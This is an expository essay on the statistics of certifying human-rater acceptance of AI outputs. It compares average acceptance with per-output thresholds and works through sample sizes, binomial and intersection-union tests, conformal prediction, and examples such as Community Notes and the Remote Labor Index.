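# Certifying that every AI output is accepted by 90 percent of raters versus certifying 90 percent average acceptance

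## The two claims and the table of ratings behind them

Evaluations of AI systems often report that "90 percent of raters accept the system's outputs," where raters are people who look at the system's answers, images or other products and accept or reject them. This can mean that each output is accepted by at least 90 percent of raters, or that acceptance averages 90 percent over all outputs and raters. In the second case, the outputs may include a few that almost everybody dislikes among many that almost everybody likes. The two readings differ in what a user can expect from any single output and in how many outputs and raters an evaluator has to sample.

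Published figures often leave unclear which of the two claims they support. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, 86.5 percent of participants agreed with the actions that a language model suggested in cases of suicide risk, partner violence or substance misuse. This figure pools judgments of different outputs, because some participants saw responses from GPT-4 and others from Claude, and the vignettes differed too. Agreement with any one response may have been much higher or lower. *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients* reports that 79 percent of answers earned an "agree" or "strongly agree" for clarity, which seems to be a percentage of answers rather than of raters. But the expert raters hardly agreed on which answers were clear. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 under perfect agreement and near 0 under none, was −0.18, so it is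 hard to read the 79 percent as the share of answers that the experts jointly approved.

In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) tested ten chatbots for rheumatology patients in Germany. Users gave a "like" to 2,481 of the 2,671 responses they rated, or 92.9 percent. Each response had one rater, the user who had asked the question. A single rating gives almost no evidence of whether 90 percent of patients would like the same response, so these data bear on average acceptance but hardly at all on the acceptance of individual outputs.

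### Rows, columns and three claims

The ratings form a table with a row for each output and a column for each rater. A cell holds 1 if the rater accepts the output and 0 if not.

Real judgments don't always come as ones and zeros. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked raters 16 safety questions about each of 350 chatbot conversations. They counted a conversation as unsafe for a given rater if any answer was "yes", as safe if all were "no", and as unsure otherwise. About 6 percent of the ratings were unsure. Whoever builds the table has to decide whether to count those as ones or zeros, and the choice matters for a 90 percent claim because 6 points is more than half of the 10 points of rejection the claim allows.

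Now let the columns run over the whole rater population, meaning all the people whose acceptance the claim is about and not just those who took part in a study. The share of ones in row i is p_i, the acceptance rate of output i. The mean of p_i over the outputs that the claim covers is μ, the average acceptance. Three claims follow:

- The average claim: μ is at least 0.9.
- The every-output claim: p_i is at least 0.9 for each output covered.
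- The share claim: at least a stated share of outputs, such as 95 percent, have p_i of at least 0.9.

To certify a claim is to support it with a procedure that has at most a 5 percent chance of passing a false claim. A true claim can remain uncertified because nobody has collected enough ratings.

### Three tables with ninety acceptances each

Suppose for now that the rater population is ten people and the system only ever produces ten outputs. The table is then complete, so there is nothing to estimate. Here are three ways to fill it, each with 90 ones and 10 zeros, where each digit is one rater's judgment of one output.

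```
             Scattered      One bad        One strict
             rejections     output         rater

Output 1     0111111111     1111111111     1111111110
Output 2     1011111111     1111111111     1111111110
Output 3     1101111111     1111111111     1111111110
Output 4     1110111111     1111111111     1111111110
Output 5     1111011111     1111111111     1111111110
Output 6     1111101111     1111111111     1111111110
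Output 7     1111110111     1111111111     1111111110
Output 8     1111111011     1111111111     1111111110
Output 9     1111111101     1111111111     1111111110
Output 10    1111111110     0000000000     1111111110
```

Average acceptance is 0.9 in all three, so the average claim holds each time, with nothing to spare.

With scattered rejections, exactly one rater rejects each output, a different one each time, so each p_i is 0.9 and the every-output claim holds. With one bad output, nine acceptance rates are 1 and the tenth is 0, so the every-output claim fails. In that case the share claim holds for a stated share of 90 percent but fails for 95 percent, because nine of the ten outputs pass.

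In the table with one strict rater, nine raters accept every output and the tenth accepts none. Each output is still accepted by nine raters out of ten, so the every-output claim holds. The table with scattered rejections, where each rater rejects exactly one output, has the same acceptance rate in every row, so a claim that depends only on the p_i cannot distinguish the two tables. Distinguishing them requires a claim about the columns, namely that 90 percent of people accept every output, which is true of the table with the strict rater and false of the table with scattered rejections.

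Differences between columns occur in practice. In *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management*, one evaluator judged 46 percent of DeepSeek's answers clinically applicable, and the other evaluator judged 59 percent applicable. The pooled figure was 52.5 percent.

Evaluators sometimes delete a rater's column from the table. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of their 123 raters for low-quality work, and one warning sign they used was giving every conversation the same label. In the table with one strict rater, all ten raters would show that sign, because the strict rater rejects everything and the other nine accept everything. If the evaluator deletes only the strict rater for disagreeing with the rest, acceptance rises from 90 to 100 percent. That deletion is sensible if the strict rater was clicking without reading, but if the rater meant the rejections, it changes the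 population that the claim is about.

### Why the implication runs one way

The every-output claim implies the average claim. Let the claim cover M outputs, each with p_i ≥ 0.9:

p_1 + p_2 + … + p_M ≥ 0.9 × M,

and dividing by M gives μ ≥ 0.9.

The table with one bad output shows that 90 percent average acceptance does not imply that every output is accepted by 90 percent of raters. An average of 0.9 limits how many outputs can have low acceptance, but any particular output could still be one of them.

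The implication carries over to certification, because the every-output claim is false whenever the average claim is false. So a procedure that passes a false every-output claim at most 5 percent of the time will also pass a false average claim at most 5 percent of the time when used to test the average. An evaluator who has certified every output needs no further test to certify the average, but one who has certified only the average still has to do most of the work of certifying every output.

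The every-output claim implies the share claim, but the share claim does not imply the average claim. If 95 percent of outputs have an acceptance rate of exactly 0.9 and the rest have a rate of 0, average acceptance is only 0.855.

### A finite list and an open-ended stream

So far the outputs have formed a list that someone could finish rating. A clinic, for example, might approve 150 fixed answers to common questions and never show a patient anything else. To check the every-output claim, it would then only need to pay for enough ratings of each answer.

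A deployed system that writes a new answer each time produces an endless stream of outputs. People were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Users have also tended to send more messages over time, with 50 percent more a day six months after signing up than at the start, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Raters in the 350-conversation DICES study took a median of two minutes per conversation. At that pace, rating one reply to each message from a single day in 2025 would take about 9,500 years of round-the-clock work, so evaluators can rate only a sample.

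In a stream, μ weights each output by how often the system produces it, so a random sample of outputs, each judged by randomly chosen raters, gives a fair estimate of μ. The two-line proof still works with this weighted mean in place of the plain one. The every-output claim applies equally to an answer that appears once a year and one that appears every minute, and it also covers answers the system has not yet written.

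A fixed list of questions does not produce a finite list of outputs either, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked each of three models 150 questions about respiratory health twice, in separate conversations. Clinical consistency between the two responses was 94.0 percent for ChatGPT-5.5 and 84.7 percent for Grok 4.1. The same question can therefore get an acceptable answer in one conversation and a poor one in another, which is why Xiao and colleagues remark that users "do not receive an average response".

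They also chose 50 questions at each of three levels of medical risk, without trying to match what patients really ask. An average over this list applies only to those questions, so using it for a deployed system would require reweighting them by how often patients ask them.

In the German chatbot study, by contrast, the outputs came from real use, but users chose which ones to rate, and they rated only 42.5 percent of 6,291 responses. Acceptance across all responses could range from 39 percent, if users disliked every response they left unrated, to 97 percent, if they liked them all. Both extremes are unlikely, but longer sessions drew more feedback, so the rated responses were not a random sample of the stream. The 92.9 percent acceptance among them therefore does not certify the average claim for the whole stream.

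### The raters are a sample too

The columns raise the same problem as the rows. Except in toy examples, the rater population is far larger than any group an evaluator can recruit, so the recruits are only a sample. If nine out of ten of them accept an output, its acceptance rate in the whole population may still differ from 0.9.

If only 80 percent of the population would accept an output, the every-output claim is false, but ten randomly chosen raters will still produce nine or more acceptances 38 percent of the time. For an output with an acceptance rate just under 90 percent, the chance is about 74 percent. An evaluator who passed each output that at least nine of ten raters accepted could therefore certify a false claim far more often than the 5 percent of the time that certifying allows.

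All of this assumes that there is a population to sample from, and sometimes there isn't one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes several roles for the people whose judgments developers use to train language models. Some annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Disagreement among these annotators is noise, and a yes-or-no verdict per output is often enough. Other annotators provide evidence of what a community thinks, or have authority over the system as the community's representatives. Coyne holds that representatives must be a random or representative selection of the population. For learning a community's standards, Coyne prefers the percentage of "yes" answers to a bare verdict, because the goal is to measure the spread of opinion.

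A claim about 90 percent of raters makes sense only when the annotators represent a wider group. In the respiratory study, by contrast, two physicians judged each response against a reference answer fixed in advance, and a third settled certain disagreements. They found 132 of ChatGPT-5.5's 150 first-round responses acceptable, or 88.0 percent. That percentage is a share of outputs and doesn't involve p_i, which is probably appropriate for questions with a medically correct answer.

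If there is a population, the evaluator has to specify it. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025) covers the branch of measurement theory that separates sources of error in scores. In one of its examples, prompts and raters come from universes that are in theory close to infinite, and the investigator decides which prompts and raters belong. "90 percent of raters" could mean 90 percent of adults in a country, of the system's users, or of licensed physicians, and the same output can have a different p_i for each.

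An evaluator collects K ratings for each of N sampled outputs, in the notation of Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. The two basic ways to assign raters are a crossed design, in which the same raters judge every output, and a nested design, in which each output has its own separate set of raters. Huebner and Lucht (2019), in *Generalizability Theory in R*, point out that nesting mixes together effects that a crossed design keeps apart. For example, a strict rater who rejects everything appears in a crossed table as a column of zeros. In a nested table, the same rater judges one output and leaves a single zero, which looks like an ordinary objection to that output.

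The 350 conversations in DICES form a crossed table, which Pandita and colleagues call rare. A companion set of 990 conversations is a hybrid, since each of its 173 raters judged only some of the conversations and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. According to Pandita and colleagues, hybrids are the norm, but they usually have only three to five ratings per output, from raters who mostly judge several outputs each. With five ratings, a single rejection lowers an output's score to 0.8, below the 90 percent line. Even five acceptances are weak evidence that an output is above the line, because an output with a true acceptance rate of exactly 90 percent would receive five acceptances 59 percent of the time.

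## The case for certifying average acceptance

A handful of ratings is weak evidence about any single output, but certifying average acceptance doesn't require knowing how good any single output is. Average acceptance, μ, is the probability that a random member of the rater population accepts a random output. It is also a random user's chance of getting an acceptable output, before the user knows which output is coming.

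Suppose an email assistant drafts replies, and rejecting a draft takes the user ten seconds. Over 1,000 drafts with average acceptance μ, the expected time lost is 1,000 × (1 − μ) × 10 seconds, or about 17 minutes if μ is 0.9. This is the same whether the rejections are scattered over many drafts or concentrated on a few terrible ones, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when rejections aren't independent.

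In such cases, insisting on the every-output claim can favor the worse system. Suppose exactly 90 percent of people accept each draft from one assistant. For a second assistant, 99 percent of people accept each draft, except for one draft in fifty that nobody accepts. Only the first assistant satisfies the every-output claim. Most people would still prefer the second, because its average acceptance is 97 percent, so users reject only three drafts in a hundred, compared with ten from the first.

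This argument holds only if each rejection does little harm and can be reversed, and if the harms add up, so that ten deleted drafts are ten times as bad as one. It would not apply to advice about drug doses, where one bad answer can do harm that many good answers don't make up for.

### Sample sizes with one rating per output

To test the average claim, an evaluator can draw N outputs at random and send each to a different randomly chosen rater. A random rater accepts output i with probability p_i, and the mean of p_i over the possible draws is μ, so the share of outputs accepted is an unbiased estimate of μ.

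Because no output or rater appears twice, the ratings are also independent. The number of rejections follows a binomial distribution that depends only on N and μ, so the evaluator doesn't need to model how outputs differ.

The evaluator next sets a limit on rejections that a system with μ = 0.9 would meet at most 5 percent of the time. The remaining question is how many ratings give a good system a reasonable chance of passing, usually taken to be 80 percent and called the power of the test. Exact binomial calculations give these figures:

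| True μ | Ratings | Rejections allowed | Chance of passing if μ were 0.9 | Chance of passing at the true μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 180 | 11 | 4.6% | 80.8% |
| 0.93 | 560 | 44 | 4.9% | 81.2% |

With 180 ratings, then, the observed acceptance has to reach 93.9 percent before the evaluator can certify 90. A normal approximation shows how the number of ratings depends on the margin:

N ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(μ(1 − μ))) / (μ − 0.9)]²

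The value 1.645 corresponds to the 5 percent error rate and 0.842 to the 80 percent power. The formula gives about 1,300 ratings if the true average is 0.92 and about 5,400 if it is 0.91. A system with a true average of exactly 0.9 satisfies the claim, but it will fail the test at least 95 percent of the time, no matter how many ratings the evaluator collects.

Using a different rater for each output matters more than it may seem. Suppose that 10 percent of raters reject everything and the rest accept everything, and that the evaluator gets the 180 ratings from 18 people who judge ten outputs each. Each strict rater then adds ten rejections, so the system stays within the limit of 11 if the sample includes at most one strict rater. That happens 45 percent of the time, although μ is only 0.9. The error rate would be the same if ten raters judged each of 18 outputs and all raters rejected the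 same 10 percent of the system's outputs and accepted the rest.

The evaluation of the German rheumatology chatbots came fairly close to the right design. The chatbots received 190 rejections, whereas a system with μ = 0.9 would have received about 267. This result would have been more than enough to certify the average if the rated responses had been a random sample and each rater had rated only one.

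### Error bars for model evaluations

AI developers were slow to adopt this kind of calculation. In November 2024, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found error bars "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer evaluations. Miller proposed treating the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of questions. The score then estimates the population's mean, and its standard error for N questions is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √N. For scores of 0 or 1 with mean s, this is √(s(1 − s)/N), or 1.6 percentage points for 95 percent acceptance in 180 ratings.

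Using the standard error to set the limit relies on the central limit theorem, and the resulting approximation is slightly too lenient at this sample size and so close to 100 percent. Suppose an evaluator certifies the average whenever the observed share minus 1.645 standard errors is at least 0.9. With 180 ratings, this rule allows up to 12 rejections, and it would pass a system with μ just under 0.9 about 8 percent of the time. The exact binomial limit is 11 rejections, which keeps the chance of wrongly certifying a system below 5 percent, and it is just as easy to compute.

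Miller also split the variance of a score into a part that comes from which questions were drawn and a part that comes from chance in answering them. The same split works for ratings. If each of N outputs gets K ratings, all from different raters, the variance of the estimated average is

Var(p_i)/N + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(N × K).

The first term shrinks only as the number of outputs grows, while the second depends only on the total number of ratings, N × K. Spreading a fixed number of ratings over as many outputs as possible is therefore never worse than concentrating them on fewer. A theorem discussed later also supports collecting one label per item.

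In one of Miller's examples, question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Scoring two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and no number of answers per question can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions would cut it by half.

Related questions, like raters who judge many outputs, make a score look more precise than it is if the analyst ignores the grouping. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error of one model's score tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Miller's framework doesn't separately account for the people who grade the answers, but by 2026 Pandita and colleagues were modeling both annotators and the items they judge.

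### Certifying one of several versions

Developers often have several versions of a system, such as ten different prompts, and are willing to release any version that passes. If all ten have an average acceptance just under 0.9 and each is tested separately with a 5 percent error rate, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40 percent.

*Learn then Test* (2021) presents a method for avoiding this. The developer chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each output, such as the share of its raters who reject it. The method controls the risk, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines as the expected loss on a random test point. With the rejection share as the loss, the risk is 1 − μ.

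For each version, the developer then tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds 0.1, and corrects for the number of tests. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent by ten and test each version at 0.5 percent. With a true average of 0.95, this takes about 370 ratings per version instead of 180. The developer can also fix an order in advance, test each version at the full 5 percent and stop at the first failure. This avoids the extra ratings but risks stopping before reaching a good version. With either correction, the chance of certifying even one version whose risk is above 0.1 is at most 5 percent.

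The method also works for losses between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of raters who rejected an output, or a weighted loss that counts a dangerous error more than a clumsy sentence. The binomial calculation no longer applies to such losses, but Hoeffding's inequality still gives a valid test as long as the losses are independent. The Hoeffding test requires more outputs, however. If the observed loss is 5 percent, it takes about 600 outputs to rule out a risk above 10 percent, while the exact binomial test can do so with 120 outputs, each given a single yes-or-no rating, and six rejections. Sharper inequalities close part of this gap.

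An evaluator who certifies average acceptance can give serious errors more weight, but the certificate still bounds only a mean, so a version can pass even if a few of its outputs have the maximum loss.

### Conformal prediction when raters disagree

A method can keep track of disagreement between raters without guaranteeing anything about each output. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) offers a good example. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's single answer into a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, say 90 percent. It scores the correct answers in a set of calibration examples and chooses a cutoff that about 90 percent of them clear. The prediction set for a new example contains every answer that scores above the cutoff.

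In dermatology, the correct answer is usually decided by a majority vote among doctors looking at a photograph, and the doctors often disagree. Stutz and colleagues calibrated prediction sets to cover 72 percent of the voted labels and found that coverage of the experts' own annotations fell about 10 percent short of that target. They instead draw the calibration label at random, in proportion to how plausible the experts considered each condition. If each expert gives one label and a third of them choose eczema, eczema is the calibration label a third of the time.

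The guarantee then concerns the probability that a set covers a random expert's label, averaged over examples. If we replace that event with a random rater accepting the output, the coverage of one example corresponds to p_i and the guaranteed average corresponds to μ. Suppose the experts are unanimous on half the photographs and the sets always cover their label, while on the other half the sets cover only 80 percent of the experts' labels. Average coverage is 90 percent, even though coverage of the ambiguous photographs is below that.

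Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is "marginal across examples and classes" and that their samples don't allow the usual finite-sample bounds on coverage for a given example.

As with the average claim, one randomly drawn label per calibration example is enough for the full guarantee. Drawing several labels per example makes coverage vary less from one calibration set to the next, but it lowers the provable guarantee from 90 to 80 percent. In experiments, coverage still stays close to 90 percent. Stutz and colleagues can recover almost all of the lost 10 points by setting aside some calibration examples for a correction.

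### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark whose automation rate is a prominent current example of an average measure. The benchmark covers 240 freelance projects, from architecture to audio production, that took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. The automation rate is the share of projects for which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

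The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. If the 240 projects are treated as a random sample, the 15.8 percent has a margin of error of about 4.6 points.

In Mazeika and colleagues' protocol, three people judge each project independently and the majority decides. The automation rate is therefore the share of projects that win a majority, which is not exactly the average acceptance μ. If a share p of evaluators would accept a project, a majority of three accepts it with probability 3p² − 2p³, which differs from p by p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). That difference is at most half the probability that two evaluators disagree. Evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, so if this is agreement between pairs, the automation rate was within 2.8 percentage points of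 average acceptance. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex, and the gap could then grow.

Despite the argument for one rating per output, collecting three makes sense when outputs cost much more than ratings. A judgment took only 11.4 minutes on average, while the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computation per project.

The verdicts must also come from the raters whose acceptance is being certified. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and tuned it on earlier models, for which it matched the human acceptance rate of about 3 percent. But it accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 percent. Collecting more of the judge's verdicts would have given a more precise estimate of its own acceptance rate without bringing that estimate closer to the human rate.

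Any average also depends on how it weights the outputs. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same automation rate at launch, 2.1 percent, but Sonnet's completed projects were worth $1,280 and Grok's only $858. A company that wants to know how much of its freelance bill AI could replace would find an average weighted by price more useful than the automation rate.

### Rejections concentrated on a few outputs

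The main objection to certifying the average is that rejections may be concentrated on a few outputs, as in the table with one bad output. If the bad outputs share a feature, such as a language or a type of request, some users will get almost only bad outputs. When the Remote Labor Index launched, Mazeika and colleagues found successes mostly in audio, images, writing and data retrieval, so the overall rate was a poor guide for a client who needed a floor plan.

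One reply is to demand a higher average. If μ is at least 0.99, at most one output in a hundred can be universally rejected. A later section covers what such a target implies for outputs below the 90 percent line. Certifying the higher target takes more ratings. The minimum is 299 with no rejections, and a system with a true average of 0.995 needs roughly 2,000 for an 80 percent chance of passing. Each sampled output still needs only one rating, and the method requires no assumptions about how the bad outputs are distributed.

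An evaluator who suspects a particular weakness can also certify the average separately for each category. Testing five languages with 180 ratings each would take 900 ratings. But if the true average is 0.95 in every language, all five would pass only 34 percent of the time, and raising that to 80 percent takes about 300 ratings per language. The evaluator also has to think of the categories in advance. If the bad outputs share no feature that anybody thought to check, only the higher overall target limits their number.

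## The case for certifying every output

A higher target for average acceptance makes badly received outputs rarer, but it doesn't help the person who gets one, because people receive outputs one at a time. If a widow asks a chatbot for help with a eulogy and gets a text that most people would find callous, she isn't helped by the thousands of good eulogies it wrote for other families.

A supermajority rule normally applies to each decision separately. If a legislature needs two-thirds of the votes to override a veto, a bill with 60 percent fails, even if another bill gets 80 percent and the average of the two is above two-thirds. Someone who reads that "90 percent of raters accept the system's outputs" may well think that each output meets the threshold, and a certificate for the average would then mislead them.

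Developers can also pad an average. Suppose a system answers 50 hard questions, and 80 percent of people would accept each answer. If the developer adds 50 easy questions whose answers everyone accepts, the average acceptance μ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, although the answers to the hard questions have not changed. The every-output claim stays false until the developer improves those answers or removes them from the list.

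Only the worse of the previous section's two email assistants satisfied the every-output claim, which seems to count against this position. A defender of the claim can ask for the better assistant with its few hopeless drafts removed, but this works only if somebody can find those drafts before users see them.

### Community Notes

The social network X runs a system of this kind, called Community Notes. Volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X says it publishes a note if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* has a similar rule, which requires agreement on a note from people who disagreed about earlier ones.

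Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to submit notes to X under the same rule. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) defends this by arguing that the system's legitimacy should come from the people who judge the notes, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

The first version of the rule was a plain supermajority. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) reports that a note needed five ratings to get a verdict, and at least 84 percent of its ratings had to be "helpful". A note with only five ratings therefore needed all five to be "helpful", since four out of five is 80 percent. This is a weak test, because a note that only 60 percent of contributors would call helpful still gets five out of five about 8 percent of the time. Other researchers had also pointed out that organized groups could exploit the rule.

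Wojcik and colleagues used a model that predicts each rating as the sum of four parts: how readily contributors in general call notes helpful, how lenient the particular rater is, how well the note fits that rater's viewpoint, and a score for the note itself. The model learns the viewpoints from past ratings. If only one political camp likes a note, the viewpoint part explains most of the praise and the note's own score stays low. A note goes public when its own score passes a threshold.

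Notes with few ratings face a further hurdle because the fitting procedure pulls their scores toward zero, as Li and Bakker (2026) point out in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. In practice, a note needs at least ten ratings to be shown, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

X applies a threshold to every note, but the threshold isn't p_i ≥ 0.9, because a note's score is not a share of any population and contributors choose which notes to rate. Ten ratings would also be too few to certify 90 percent acceptance, since an output just below 90 percent gets ten acceptances in a row 35 percent of the time.

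X also uses an average to decide how many notes each AI writer may submit. This average, called the hit rate, is the number of the writer's notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by all its recent notes that count. A writer with a hit rate of 10 percent may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent may submit 500. Whatever the writer's hit rate, each note still has to be rated helpful by its own raters.

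The rule requires many ratings. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers the seven months from September 2025, each successful AI note took 304 ratings, including those spent on notes that failed, compared with 908 for human notes. Li and Bakker found that 13 percent of the notes from their own AI writer reached helpful status on X. When they recalculated the results for a subset of notes, using only ratings from people who had rated every note on the same post, about eight ratings per note remained and only 2.4 percent of the AI notes reached the threshold. They attribute the low figure to the loss of ratings.

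### Juries and opposing sides

Each item can also have its own population of judges. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, applied this idea to detecting toxic comments. They trained a model to predict how each of 17,280 annotators would label a comment. A moderator then specifies the makeup of a jury, say six men and six women. The program draws many juries that fit, predicts every juror's vote and reports the verdict of the median jury. When 18 moderators designed juries, 14 percent of the classifications changed.

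In one example of jury learning, a news-sharing site reserves four of the twelve jury seats for women when an article is about women's rights. An average over all comments and annotators can't represent that choice. But jury learning produces predictions, which can't certify what real people would accept. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average. Its default rule also requires only a majority, whereas a 90 percent rule would require 11 of the 12 jurors.

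Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed a different standard for answers to controversial questions. People on each side say whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the best answer is the one with the highest level of approval shared by all sides. There is no fixed approval threshold. Stray suggests that the best possible answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might get only 20 percent approval from each side.

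An output can be accepted by 90 percent of raters even when much of a minority rejects it. Suppose 80 percent of the population is on one side of an issue and all of them accept an answer, while only half of the other side does. The answer's acceptance rate is 90 percent, so it passes. An evaluator who cares about this has to test the answer on each side separately.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tried the standard on 20 contested American issues. Readers scored their approval of 1,600 AI responses from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"), for a total of 29,736 readings. Responses with one paragraph for each side did best overall, averaging 0.68 among readers on the more conservative side and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side.

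A score of 0.69 is an average rating, not the percentage of people who approved. "Agree" counts as 0.75, so even an answer that everybody mildly liked would score only 0.75. But Stray and colleagues also averaged each reader's answers to seven questions, about matters such as approval, fairness and trust, and only 37 percent of these averages reached 0.75. Getting 90 percent of each side to approve therefore seems unachievable for most of these responses. A developer who insists on 90 percent may have to leave some political questions off the list.

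Each response in the study had only about 19 readers, counting both sides, which is too few to certify 90 percent acceptance even if every reader approves.

### The test for one output

To certify one output, an evaluator shows it to K different people drawn at random from the rater population. If the output's true acceptance rate p_i were just under 0.9, all K would accept it with a probability of almost 0.9^K, which first falls below 5 percent at K = 29, where it is 4.7 percent. So if all 29 raters accept the output, the evaluator can certify with 95 percent confidence that p_i is at least 0.9.

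The evaluator can allow one rejection by collecting more ratings. With 46 ratings, the chance of at most one rejection at a true rate of 0.9 is

0.9^46 + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9^45 = 4.8 percent,

so 45 acceptances in 46 ratings are also enough. The evaluator has to choose between these tests in advance. Somebody who plans on 29 ratings, gets one rejection and then extends the sample to 46 has given the output two chances to pass.

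These small tests rarely pass a false claim, but they fail many good outputs. If 95 percent of people would accept an output, it gets 29 acceptances in a row only 23 percent of the time. More ratings help:

| Ratings | Rejections allowed | Passes if p_i is 0.9 | Passes if p_i is 0.95 | Passes if p_i is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 22.6% | 74.7% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32.3% | 92.2% |
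| 89 | 4 | 5.0% | 53.9% | 99.8% |
| 180 | 11 | 4.6% | 80.8% | over 99.9% |
| 526 | 41 | 5.0% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The row with 180 ratings uses the same test that certified the average for a whole system in the previous section, but here it certifies only one output.

### Certifying a list of 100 outputs

Suppose a developer wants to certify that each output in a fixed list of 100 has an acceptance rate of at least 0.9. The evaluator can test each output separately with a 5 percent error rate and certify the list only if every output passes. The chance of a false certificate is then at most 5 percent, even though a few bad outputs could easily pass by luck across 100 tests. If the claim is false, at least one output is below 0.9, and the evaluator makes a mistake only if that output passes. Requiring the other 99 to pass as well can only make a false certificate less likely.

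Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Roger Berger developed it in 1982 for products that have to meet several standards at once. It needs no correction for the number of tests, and the 5 percent limit holds even if the same people rate all 100 outputs.

Certifying every output this way has low statistical power. Suppose each of 100 outputs has a true acceptance rate of 0.95 and its own set of raters. Each output passes the 29-rating test with a probability of 0.226, so all 100 pass with a probability of 0.226^100, which is less than 1 in 10^64. With 180 ratings per output, the chance that all 100 pass is still below one in a billion.

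For a list of 100 outputs to have an 80 percent chance of passing as a whole, each output must have about a 99.8 percent chance of passing. This takes 526 ratings per output, with up to 41 rejections allowed, or 52,600 ratings in total. Certifying the average takes 180 ratings in total. At two minutes per rating, the pace of the raters in the DICES study, certifying the average would take six hours and certifying the list about 1,750.

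Even this is optimistic, because it assumes all the outputs are equally good. An output with a true acceptance rate of 0.91 meets the 90 percent requirement but would fail the 526-rating test about four times in five, so the whole list would usually fail if it contained even one such output.

### Shorter lists and better outputs

Defenders of the every-output claim can reply to the cost objection that the list can be shorter. With ten outputs instead of 100, and the same true rate of 0.95, about 360 ratings per output give an 80 percent chance that all pass, which reduces the total to 3,600. A clinic might certify each of its answers about overdoses and chest pain this way, and certify only the average for answers about opening hours and parking. Defenders can also reply that the clinic pays for the ratings once and can show the same answers for years, as long as the answers and the patients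 stay much the same.

Better outputs need fewer ratings each. If all 100 outputs have a true acceptance rate of 0.99, then collecting 89 ratings per output and allowing up to four rejections gives an 81 percent chance that they all pass. This takes 8,900 ratings in total, about a sixth of the number needed when the true rates are 0.95. Spending money on rewriting the outputs before the test may therefore help more than spending it on raters.

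The largest AI writer on Community Notes drafts more notes than it submits, and other models screen the drafts for helpfulness and sourcing. During four weeks in June 2026, it drafted notes for 76,787 posts from the broadest feed that X offers to AI writers and submitted notes for 8,981 of them. Raters made notes public on 946 of those posts. Miller and colleagues report that, across all feeds, this writer supplied 52 percent of the notes that reached helpful status but received 22 percent of the ratings. The screening saved raters a lot of work, but it was far from good enough to replace them.

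Certifying every output this way requires a fixed list of outputs. Nobody can collect 29 ratings of a new answer before its only reader sees it, so an open-ended stream of outputs needs a different kind of claim.

### Withholding the outputs that fail

A developer who doesn't need the whole list can test every output and publish only those that pass. The developer can then promise users that every published output has an acceptance rate of at least 0.9.

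Releasing each output that passes, regardless of the others, requires a correction for the number of tests. When the certificate covered the whole list, one failure was enough to prevent a false certificate. Now any bad output that passes by luck makes the promise false. If all 100 outputs had acceptance rates just under 0.9 and each needed 29 acceptances in a row, about five would pass on average, and the chance that at least one did would be 99 percent.

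The Bonferroni correction, used earlier for ten versions of a system, here divides the 5 percent among the 100 outputs. Each test then has an error rate of 0.05 percent, so the chance that any output below 90 percent acceptance gets published is at most 100 × 0.05 = 5 percent. An output with no rejections now needs 73 acceptances instead of 29, because 0.9^73 is 0.046 percent, while 0.9^72 is just over the 0.05 percent limit.

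How many outputs survive depends on how good they are and on how many rejections the test allows:

| Ratings per output | Rejections allowed | Published on average if every p_i is 0.95 | Published on average if every p_i is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 0 | 2 | 48 |
| 116 | 2 | 7 | 89 |
| 541 | 32 | 86 | 100 |

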